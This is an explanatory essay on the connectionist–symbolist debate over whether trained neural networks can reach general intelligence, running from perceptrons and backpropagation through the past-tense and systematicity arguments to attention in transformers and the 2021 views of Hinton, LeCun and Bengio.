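# Connectionists and symbolists on whether trained networks can reach general intelligence

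## What early networks could not do, and how trained hidden layers answered it

Connectionists and symbolists disagree about how a machine or a brain can be intelligent. Connectionists hold that intelligence can arise in networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Symbolists hold that it requires structured symbols, such as the formulas of logic, and operations that depend on their structure. The dispute bears on whether training alone could give a network general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across the whole range of tasks people can do, including new ones.

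Each unit in such a network takes in numbers from other units or from outside, multiplies each by a weight (the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another) and adds up the results. In the simplest kind, the unit turns on if the total exceeds a threshold and otherwise stays off. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are right. To build a machine that forms English past tenses, a symbolist would write a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, plus a list of exceptions, while a connectionist would train a network on many pairs like "walk" and "walked". Feldman introduced the term "connectionist models" in 1981 (McClelland, 1988), but the machines themselves are a generation older.

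### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the best known of them, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study that appeared in 1969, kept the name for an abstract class of machine. Their perceptron gives a yes-or-no answer about a figure X, which is a set of black points on a surface. It has a fixed stock of partial tests φ, each of which returns 1 or 0 (one test might ask whether a certain three points are all black). Each test has a weight α, and the machine has a threshold θ. It answers yes if and only if

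Σ α·φ(X) > θ

This is a weighted vote. One of the book's examples is a seesaw with seven evenly spaced places for pebbles, numbered from left to right. Test i checks whether there is a pebble at place i and has weight i − 4. With a threshold of 0, the perceptron outputs yes exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

Learning changes a perceptron's weights and threshold but never its tests. Rosenblatt had proved that a simple correction rule will find weights that give every right answer if such weights exist, and Minsky and Papert asked when they do.

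They do not exist for "exclusive or", the task of answering 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Take a single unit that sees only the two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: w₁ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative by the first inequality, 2θ is at least as large as θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality. The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* describes the same fact geometrically. If the four input pairs are the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two "yes" corners from the two "no" corners.

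A network can compute XOR (exactly one input is on) with two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Both hidden units receive the two inputs with weights of 1. The first has a threshold of 0.5, so it computes OR (at least one input is on). The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND (both are on). The output unit takes OR with weight +1 and AND with weight −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

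| Inputs | OR | AND | Total at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The theorem about connected figures

Exclusive-or is a tiny problem, and a perceptron can solve it with one extra test on both inputs together. The book's more serious results concern geometry. Some properties of a figure are easy to determine by a weighted vote over small tests. For example, a figure fails to be convex only if it contains two points with a missing point on the line between them, so tests on three points each are enough. Whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, is not easy to determine this way, though the question sounds similar.

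A perceptron is diameter-limited if each of its tests depends only on points within some fixed distance of one another. Minsky and Papert proved that no such perceptron can distinguish connected figures from disconnected ones. Their proof uses four long figures, X₀₀, X₁₀, X₀₁ and X₁₁, which differ only at their left and right ends. Only X₁₀ and X₀₁ are connected. Each figure can be made from three long parallel bars, with a short upright at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar (0) or the bottom bar (1). If both uprights go to the top, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go to the bottom, the top bar is disconnected. If one goes to the top and the other to the bottom, all three bars are connected.

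Suppose a diameter-limited perceptron classifies all four figures correctly, and the bars are too long for any test to cover both ends. Let s be the weighted sum minus the threshold, so that s must be positive for the connected figures and zero or negative for the others. Changing X₀₀ to X₁₀ affects only the tests near the left end and must raise s by some amount a, enough to make it positive. Changing X₀₀ to X₀₁ affects only the tests near the right end and must raise s by some positive amount b. X₁₁ contains both changes, and since no test covers both ends, s rises by a + b. Raising s by a already makes it positive, and b is positive, so the perceptron wrongly classifies X₁₁ as connected.

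The algebra is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure replacing the two inputs. It holds however the weights were set, so more training cannot help. The book extends the result to perceptrons whose tests can each cover widely scattered points, but only a limited number of them. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares that wraps round at the edges, a perceptron for connectedness needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points, so it is hardly combining small pieces of evidence any more.

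Minsky and Papert also criticized how perceptrons learn. They saw little value in the guarantee that a perceptron will eventually find the right weights, since a machine that simply tried every setting would find them too. They cared about speed, and showed that for some geometric tasks the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. They did not oppose learning machines, but held that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure."

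### What the book left unproved, and how people read it

These theorems concern a single weighted vote over restricted tests. They do not show that networks with hidden units share the same limits. The book's list of machines includes the "Gamba perceptron", whose tests are themselves threshold units, as in the exclusive-or network above. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that enough hidden units, with the right connections, can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. Nobody then had a dependable way to train hidden units.

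Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, points to two pages near the end of the book where Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive" judgment that extensions of the perceptron, such as added layers, would prove "sterile". Many readers did not separate this opinion from what the book had proved. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, the message that reached funding agencies was that perceptrons don't work.

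Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the episode as a fairy tale. Neural networks are Snow White, the symbolic programmers are a jealous sister who wants the Defense Department's research money, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White, who bring back a pig's heart instead. Papert wrote that people took their book as proof that the network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and conceded that the book misled readers by suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the network approach. He also wrote that more than half the book reports things perceptrons can do.

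The book was only one cause of the decline that followed. Berkeley points out that symbolic programs of the late 1960s, such as one that solved algebra problems stated in restricted English, looked far more impressive than anything networks could then do. Minsky had also helped build one of the first learning machines in 1951, with a design that would now be called connectionist, so he had not always opposed the approach.

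### Backpropagation

Hidden units are hard to train because the trainer knows what each output unit should have given but not what each hidden unit should have given. Backpropagation solves this by computing how much each weight in the network contributed to the error. Rumelhart and two colleagues described it in the 1985 report, and they acknowledged that David Parker had independently derived a similar rule and that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar scheme.

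The method first replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Feed in an example and compute the output o of every unit, layer by layer.
2. For each output unit with target t, compute an error signal δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o). The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the S-curve. It is largest when the unit is undecided between on and off.
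3. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds, multiply each by the weight of the connection to that unit, add them up, and multiply the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o). The result is the hidden unit's error signal. With several hidden layers, repeat this from the top layer down.
4. Change every weight by a small constant times the error signal of the unit at its receiving end times the output of the unit at its sending end.

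Each round of training changes the weights slightly to reduce the total squared error. The weights have to start as small random numbers, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical error signals and stay identical. Training could stop in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error but the network is still wrong. Rumelhart and colleagues taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and reported only two such failures.

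When a network was trained on parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs is on, its hidden units learned to count the active inputs. One came on if at least one input was on, the next if at least two were, and so on. With two inputs, this is the OR-and-AND network, in which one hidden unit computes OR and the other computes AND. In another test, the network had to pass eight patterns through only three hidden units, and it developed its own compact code for them.

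One exclusive-or run reached its solution after 558 sweeps through the four input pairs, or 2,232 presentations. Rumelhart and colleagues saw runs like this as grounds for optimism about local minima and learning time. Papert thought believers could cite the number as evidence that neural networks were alive, and doubters as evidence that they were barely alive. He asked why this task should need so many repetitions. A network learns much faster when it has to pick out only one of the two "yes" cases instead of both, and *Perceptrons* had proved that there is no limit to how much harder tasks can become when they are combined in this way.

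Minsky and Papert made the point more harshly in a chapter they added to the 1988 reissue of their book. In Papert's summary, they suggested that the new connectionism might rest on quicksand, since all its demonstrations were toy-sized and no theory showed that performance would hold up at realistic sizes. This was a fair description of the evidence in 1988 but a poor forecast, given the later success of deep learning, which uses the same method to train networks with many hidden layers.

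### Rules without rules: the past-tense model

The 1985 report became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. The group aimed to do much more than present a training method. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton open the work by asking what makes people smarter than machines. They look for the answer in the kind of machinery that does the processing, rather than in better software, the answer one would expect from artificial intelligence. In a network with distributed representations, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit also helps to represent other things. The network stores what it has learned in weights that all its memories share, so similar items reinforce one another and the network generalizes without further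 instruction.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a rule can describe language without being stated anywhere in the process that produces it. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. They chose the past tense because symbolists regularly cited it as evidence that people learn rules. Young children first say "came" and "went" correctly. Later many say "comed" or "goed", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults, and later still they return to the correct forms. The usual explanation was that the child had discovered a rule and was overusing it.

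Their model converted the sound of a verb into a pattern over 460 input units. It first broke the word into overlapping triples of sounds, so that "came" became (start, k, a), (k, a, m) and (a, m, end). Each input unit stood for a triple of broad phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow. The 460 output units coded the past tense in the same way. Every input unit connected directly to every output unit, with no hidden layer between them. The roughly 212,000 weights started at zero, and the model adjusted them using Rosenblatt's perceptron learning rule.

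Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each one ten times. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. Performance on the common irregulars fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For roughly twenty rounds the model favoured forms like "comed" over the correct ones, then slowly recovered. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420.

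The model was tested on 86 verbs that were not in its training. It got over 90 percent of the output features right, and almost 85 percent even on the irregular verbs, where guessing would give 50. Producing whole words was harder. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the model produced the correct past tense and no other strong response. For another 12 it produced the correct form along with a rival, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for the last six, including "jump" and "pump", it produced nothing above the cut-off. Among the irregular verbs, it produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged". It also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland replied that children do not follow rules perfectly either. In a classic 1958 experiment, children gave the regular ending to invented verbs only 51 percent of the time.

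The verb model had no hidden layer, so it was essentially a perceptron, and it worked because its designers had chosen features that suited the task. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge this in the 1985 report, listing the model among systems that simply assume a plausible internal representation instead of learning one. The most debated evidence against rules therefore did not depend on backpropagation. The model fits Minsky and Papert's remark about prior structure rather well.

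### Pinker and Prince's objections, and the reply

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince criticized Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn the past tense. They praised its precision, which they thought almost unheard of in research on child language, but argued that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that occur in no human language, and got a large share of its test words wrong. They also rejected its explanation of errors like "comed" and "goed" as demonstrably incorrect. The model produces these errors when many regular verbs are suddenly added to its training, and Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that this schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary grows.

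Homophones are the simplest example of the problem. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the model receives the same input for both and cannot give "rang" for one and "wrung" for the other. A symbolic account can, because it treats sound as only one of a word's properties. This objection reflects Pinker and Prince's main argument for rules, which is that linguists posit them to divide a complicated pattern into simple parts that feed one another, and not only to explain how speakers handle new words. For example, one rule adds the past-tense ending, and a separate pronunciation rule makes it a "t" in "walked" and a "d" in "jogged". A network that goes from stem to past tense in a single step combines the two rules.

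The objections to this model are hard to answer. It is less certain that they apply to other networks, since only a network without a hidden layer is confined to a single step, and Pinker and Prince themselves remark that hidden units matter because intermediate stages are needed. Other connectionists soon trained networks with a hidden layer on artificial verbs patterned after English ones. In a letter of the same year, Pinker and Prince made clear that they had never claimed such networks cannot learn the past tense in principle; they were asking which theory is true of people.

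A rule in the strict sense applies to any verb stem, whatever its sound or meaning, and many expect a child to acquire it suddenly. In their connectionist reply, McClelland and Patterson compare these predictions with the evidence. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and their use of it is sensitive to both the sound and the meaning of the verb, as network models predict. This counts against the strict version, but a symbolist can keep the rule by giving up suddenness or by letting memory for similar words interfere with it. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate 25 years on and found it unclear who had won, though they thought the network model's core ideas had spread to many areas of language research.

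Pinker and Prince had also drawn a distinction that outlasted the debate over verbs. In "eliminative" connectionism, networks replace rules, which survive only as rough descriptions. In "implementational" connectionism, networks carry out the rules, as circuits carry out a program, so the symbolic theory stands. They allowed for positions in between, where work on networks leads to new kinds of symbols. But Prince and Pinker (1988) warned connectionists against sliding from one claim to the other. They argued that simple networks make definite predictions and explain some things but not others, while networks general enough to compute anything explain nothing until someone specifies which rules they implement. That year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pressed connectionists to make the same choice about thought in general.

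## Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that networks cannot explain systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed with connectionists that minds contain representations, internal states that stand for things in the world, but disagreed about how these states are structured. On the symbolist view, which they called "Classical", a complex representation literally contains simpler ones, as the sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary". The representation's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together, and mental processes respond to that structure. Connectionist representations, as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood them, have no such parts and can only cause one another.

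The paper's simplest example is the inference from A&B ("A and B") to A. A network might have a node (a unit or a group of units) labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", with a connection that makes "A" active whenever "A&B" is. A symbol machine writes formulas on a tape and follows the rule that whenever a formula of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. This rule takes it from A&B to A, from C&D to C, and from (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) to (A or B or C), because the rule depends only on the formula's form. The network needs a separate connection for each of these inferences. Its "A&B" node has no parts that correspond to the parts of the label, and the network would run the same way if someone changed all the labels.

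### Productivity, systematicity and inference

People can understand indefinitely many new sentences, although their brains are finite. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this productivity, and explain it by a limited set of parts and rules that can be applied again to their own results. Everyone fails to follow a long enough sentence, but people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they lack memory rather than knowledge. A symbol machine keeps its memory separate from its program, so one can give it more tape without changing the program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine itself.

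Rumelhart and McClelland had already rejected the premise. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* they pointed out that people can hardly make sense of "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", in which clauses sit in the middle of other clauses. (The girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved.) They concluded that unlimited embedding is not essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that only this kind of embedding is hard, since people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also has clauses inside clauses. Their reply shows that people can handle some embedding, but not that their ability is unlimited in principle. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that no argument from first principles can settle that question, so they rest their case on a weaker premise.

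The objection starts from systematicity, the premise that anyone who can think or understand one thing can also think or understand its structural variants. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" is no help with "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too, and that the obvious explanation is that a thought and its structural variants consist of the same parts, arranged by the same rules. They extend the claim to animals, and were "prepared to bet" that any creature able to pick out a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out the reverse, though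 they cite no experiments for this.

Inference is also systematic. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence about four people, can also infer it from one about three. A network could easily fail only on the sentence about three people, because its nodes for these sentences have nothing in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that a designer could also build a network without such gaps, but they object that nothing in connectionist theory explains why no mind has them. A connectionist who simply assumes that all brains are systematic still has to explain what makes them so.

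### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to what Pinker and Prince called implementational connectionism, in which networks run a symbol system. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes the dilemma this leaves for connectionists. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organized. If it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to the symbolist theory.

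A connectionist might answer the objection by giving representations parts while still holding that thoughts trigger other thoughts only by association. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to "having the can but not the opener", because structure explains nothing unless mental processes respond to it. A successful reply therefore has to describe a network that has structured representations and processes that use the structure, but is not a symbol system.

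### Smolensky's tensor products

"John loves Mary" is hard to represent as a pattern of activity in a network. Suppose John is the pattern (1,0) over two units and Mary is (0,1). Adding them gives (1,1) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the sum does not distinguish who loves whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered one repair, using features like "John-agent" and "Mary-patient", where the agent does the loving and the patient receives it. They objected that the same features would represent both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". They also objected that if "John-agent" and "John-patient" are unrelated features, a mind could have one without the other, so systematicity is still unexplained.

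Smolensky (1990) developed a better method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in work that began as a response to their paper. The method gives one vector (a list of numbers) to each filler, such as John, and another to each role, such as agent. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products, which form the tensor product of the two vectors, become the activities of a grid of units. To represent a whole sentence, the network adds the grids together.

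Let agent be (1,0) and patient (0,1). Both sentences share the verb, so the example leaves it out. For John as agent, the top row of the grid is 1×1 and 1×0, and the bottom row is 0×1 and 0×0. The other bindings work in the same way:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Sum: "John loves Mary"** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mary as agent | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
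| John as patient | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sum: "Mary loves John"** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and the network can recover who loves whom. It finds the agent by multiplying each row by the agent vector, number by number, and adding the products. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the result is (1,0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the same calculation gives (0,1), the vector for Mary. Using the patient vector instead recovers the other person.

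With these simple vectors, the top left unit is active only when John is the agent, so it looks like the "John-agent" feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. But it is not an independent feature here, because the same John vector goes into both "John as agent" and "John as patient". A network that can form one binding therefore has what it needs to form the other. Resolving the confusion about Bill and Sally takes a further step, in which the network treats each clause's whole grid as a filler and binds it to a role such as "first clause". Smolensky's method allows this, but it requires more units. With two-number vectors, a grid of four units becomes a block of eight, and the number doubles again with each further level. Recovery is exact only if the role vectors are independent, meaning that no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role units as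 roles. A network of fixed size can represent structures too large for exact recovery, but its answers gradually become less accurate.

Smolensky wanted the information in a network to have a symbolic description while the processing remained connectionist, with many units acting at once on the whole pattern instead of applying rules one by one. He thought that merely implementing symbolic programs in networks would leave them "just as brittle" as before.

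### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) made two objections in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a reply to Smolensky that first appeared in 1990. One was that a tensor product does not actually contain its parts. When a symbol machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", so the word can affect what happens next. In a tensor product, the parts may be only implicit.

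The example above does not show this difficulty, because the left-hand column of the "John loves Mary" grid is John's vector. Suppose that John and agent are both (1,1), and that Mary and patient are both (1,−1). The grid for "John loves Mary" then has 2, 0 in the top row and 0, 2 in the bottom row. Neither (1,1) nor (1,−1) appears in it. Multiplying by the agent vector still gives (2,2), which is John's vector doubled, so John's vector can still be recovered. But before that calculation no set of units has John's pattern, and Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that a part present only implicitly could cause anything.

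Their other objection would hold even if implicit parts could do such work. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, quotes them as saying that the task is to explain how systematicity "could be necessary", not to show that systematic networks are possible. Smolensky can wire a network that represents "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John", but he could equally wire one that pairs "John loves Mary" with some unrelated thought. The numbers above support this. A network is systematic if it multiplies all its fillers by all its roles, but networks in general don't have to do so.

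### Chalmers's refutation

Chalmers, who first published his reply in 1990, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would rule out even networks they accept as possible. They start from a simple network with one node for each concept, show that it cannot represent structured thoughts, and claim that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference. If that were right, no network could represent structured thoughts. But everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network does represent them. The argument has no step that exempts these networks, so Chalmers concludes that something in it must be wrong. He compares it to a proof that life cannot arise on any planet, presented with the caveat that Earth is an exception.

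Chalmers traced the mistake to the claim about distributed representations. A concept with its own node has a fixed location, but a distributed network can represent John differently depending on John's role, as tensor products do. A defender could restate the 1988 argument to say that only systems with literal, symbol-like parts can represent structured thoughts. That version exempts the right networks, but Chalmers replied that it assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to show.

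He also tested whether a network can use structure that is only implicit. An encoding network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units, and to decode them. Five choices for each name and verb gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive without first decoding it into words. After training on 75 pairs, it produced the right passive for all 50 remaining sentences. It did equally well in the other direction.

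This is good evidence against the claim that only explicit parts can have causal effects, since a table of memorized pairs could not have handled new sentences. But the test was small. The encoding network had already seen all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new, and Chalmers admits that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

He answered the demand for necessity by saying that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that no one thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. The relevant question is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic mind. Connectionists had found networks with the right properties but could not yet say how development would produce them. On this answer, a good part of Fodor and McLaughlin's point stands, but as a gap in the science of development rather than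 an objection in principle. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes a middle position, arguing that the 1988 argument fails but that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples of Smolensky and Chalmers.

### Does implementation matter?

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Neurons are so slow that a mental process lasting less than a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps, or perhaps a few thousand on a generous estimate. A program that adds two numbers by repeatedly moving 1 from the second to the first would need a million rounds to add a million and a million, which most people can do in under a second. The program gives the right answer, but the slowness of neurons rules it out as a theory of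 how people add.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that the hundred-step limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains run programs the way electronic computers do, and that symbol systems can also work in parallel. Chater and Oaksford wanted to see such parallel symbol systems working in practice.

They also argued that symbol systems are bad at everyday inference. If Fred walks past the window at nine every morning to buy a newspaper, it is reasonable to infer that he is doing so today, but not if it is Christmas, or if he is being mugged, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A symbolist has to write an endless list of such exceptions into the rules. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns, and it can also store exceptions. This is a toy example, and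 Chater and Oaksford called such approaches "embryonic". But it shows that the symbolist account of inference, which looks strong on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store", covers only a small part of what people infer.

### How systematic are people?

The argument assumes that human thought is systematic. A quarter of a century later, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argued in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* that it is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn believed. People can easily work out whose age to check in a bar when the rule is that only those over 21 may drink, but they do much worse on the same logical problem in abstract terms. Even trained scientists let the subject matter influence simple logical inferences.

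Symbolists usually reply that people have the general ability and sometimes fail to use it. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that commercial symbolic programs, which have few such limits on performance, still struggled with common sense that people find effortless. The bar example seems to weaken the argument from inference more than the argument from systematicity, since someone who fails the abstract problem can still think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. O'Reilly and colleagues also thought that standard connectionist theories had not fully explained even the limited systematicity people do show, such as when they learn logic and algebra or judge whether a nonsense sentence is grammatical.

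Symbol systems also need extra assumptions to explain systematicity. A grammar that allows any noun phrase on either side of "loves" yields both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But an equally symbolic grammar could allow "John" only before the verb and "the girl" only after it, and a mind that used that grammar would not be systematic. Structured symbols therefore allow systematicity but do not guarantee it, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin said of networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves add the assumption that a word keeps roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next.

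Symbolists keep some advantage, because a rule covering all noun phrases is simpler than one with arbitrary gaps, while a collection of unrelated nodes has gaps unless someone fills them. But Smolensky's tensor product networks also treat all fillers alike, so the advantage is weaker against them than against the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn described in 1988.

### What the argument leaves open

Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what explains human thought, not what a machine could do. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, distinguish networks that serve as scientific models of the mind or brain from networks that serve as engineering tools, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone. The 1988 argument is about the first kind. Engineers do not have to explain why human minds lack certain gaps, as long as their machine lacks them too. They also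 have no reason to mind if a network that reasons well turns out to implement a symbol system.

Guest and Martin also find that before about 2010, connectionists mainly built models to explore what their theories implied, while many now want models that predict data about brains and behaviour. Accurate prediction alone would not have satisfied Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network could match everything people do without anyone knowing why people are systematic.

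The argument therefore does not show that a trained network cannot be generally intelligent. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network can run a symbol system, so on their view a network could have whatever abilities structured symbols provide. They were skeptical that training would give it those abilities. They regarded learning in networks as a kind of statistical inference, doubted that much of thought consists of that, and suggested that some human learning is more like framing hypotheses and testing them against evidence. But they did not prove that changing weights could never produce structured symbols and processes that use them. If training did produce them, connectionists would be right that intelligence can arise in a network that learns, even though it requires the structured symbols that symbolists say it does.

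## What Hinton, LeCun and Bengio concluded, together in 2021 and separately since

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led the revival of neural networks under the name deep learning. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, for this work. Hinton co-wrote the 1985 report on backpropagation, LeCun built networks that read handwritten ZIP codes, and Bengio trained a network to predict words in real sentences, whereas earlier work had used only toy data.

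In 2012 a deep network almost halved the error rate in a competition to recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs, so the complaint that networks solved only toy problems no longer held. Hinton told Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that the networks of the 1980s had mainly lacked data and computing power. Their supporters used to suggest that a thousand times as much of each might help, but it took about a million times as much. Symbolists had also expected training to get stuck at mediocre settings of the weights, but in practice it finds very good ones, though perhaps not the best. Hinton calls this an empirical result that surprised people and that theory had not predicted.

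### Similar vectors and automatic generalization

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described two paradigms. Researchers in the logic-inspired paradigm treat step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference by hand. Researchers in the brain-inspired paradigm treat learning representations from data as the essence, and design only the procedure that changes the network's weights. This description of the symbolist position is narrower than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, which required structured symbols but did not require anyone to design them.

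The article's main argument for the brain-inspired paradigm is that networks can use similarities between words to generalize. A symbol has no meaningful internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. Hinton adds in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that one can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different. A network converts each word into a vector, and vectors can be more or less alike. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they will have very similar effects on the rest of the network, so much of what it learns about one day automatically carries over to the other.

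Suppose a network represents Tuesday by the vector (1, 0.9), Thursday by (1, 0.8) and Saturday by (1, −1). A unit that signals "the office is open" has weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2. Its total is 2.9 for Tuesday, 2.8 for Thursday and 1 for Saturday, so it turns on for both weekdays but not for Saturday. A network that learned these weights from examples about Tuesday would get Thursday right without any examples about Thursday. A symbolic program could do the same with a rule about weekdays, but someone would have to write the rule and list the days it covers. The network learns its vectors by filling in missing words, which pushes words that occur in similar sentences towards similar vectors.

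Similarity can also mislead. If a museum closes only on Tuesdays, the network will tend to predict that it closes on Thursdays too, until training finds weights that magnify the small difference between the two days. Bengio and his co-authors nevertheless take the example to suggest that people reason mainly by quick, intuitive analogy, and that logical reasoning developed much later. Two similar vectors can't support so broad a claim, since people also follow rules that ignore similarity.

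### How attention works

In an ordinary network, each weight keeps its value once training is over, so a unit always takes the same proportions of the same inputs. Attention lets the network work out the proportions afresh for each input. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, stacks many layers of it. Each word has a vector in every layer, and from that vector the network uses trained weights to compute a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. It then updates each word as follows:

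1. Multiply the word's query by another word's key, number by number, and add the products. The total measures how well the two match. Do this for every word.
2. Convert the matches into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each word's value by its share and add the results.
4. Pass the sum to the next layer.

In "The cat ate because it was hungry", the word "it" might draw on several words, but this example considers only "cat" and "ate". If the query for "it" is (3, 0), the key for "cat" is (1, 0) and the key for "ate" is (0, 1), the matches are 3 and 0. To turn matches into shares, the usual method raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each match and divides each result by their total, which gives "cat" about 0.95 and "ate" about 0.05. If the values for "cat" and "ate" are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the new vector for "it" is about (9.5, 0.5), which carries mostly information about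 the cat.

In a different sentence, the same trained weights would pick out a different word. Likewise, a translation system can draw on the relevant words of the original wherever they appear. A module can also have several queries at once, which lets it collect different information from different words. Bengio and colleagues suggest that routing information this way lets a network combine familiar pieces in new ways, and so improves out-of-distribution generalization, or correct performance on cases unlike those seen in training.

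This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose simple network needed a separate connection for each inference from "A and B" to "A". Attention applies one learned calculation to whatever words arrive, much as a rule does. This makes such generality possible, but training still has to find queries and keys that pick out the right words. Attention by itself also ignores word order, so it could not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" unless the word vectors also carried information about position.

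### What the three conceded

*Deep Learning for AI* reports that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio expected more data and computation to improve such systems greatly, but they also wrote that there were "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone."

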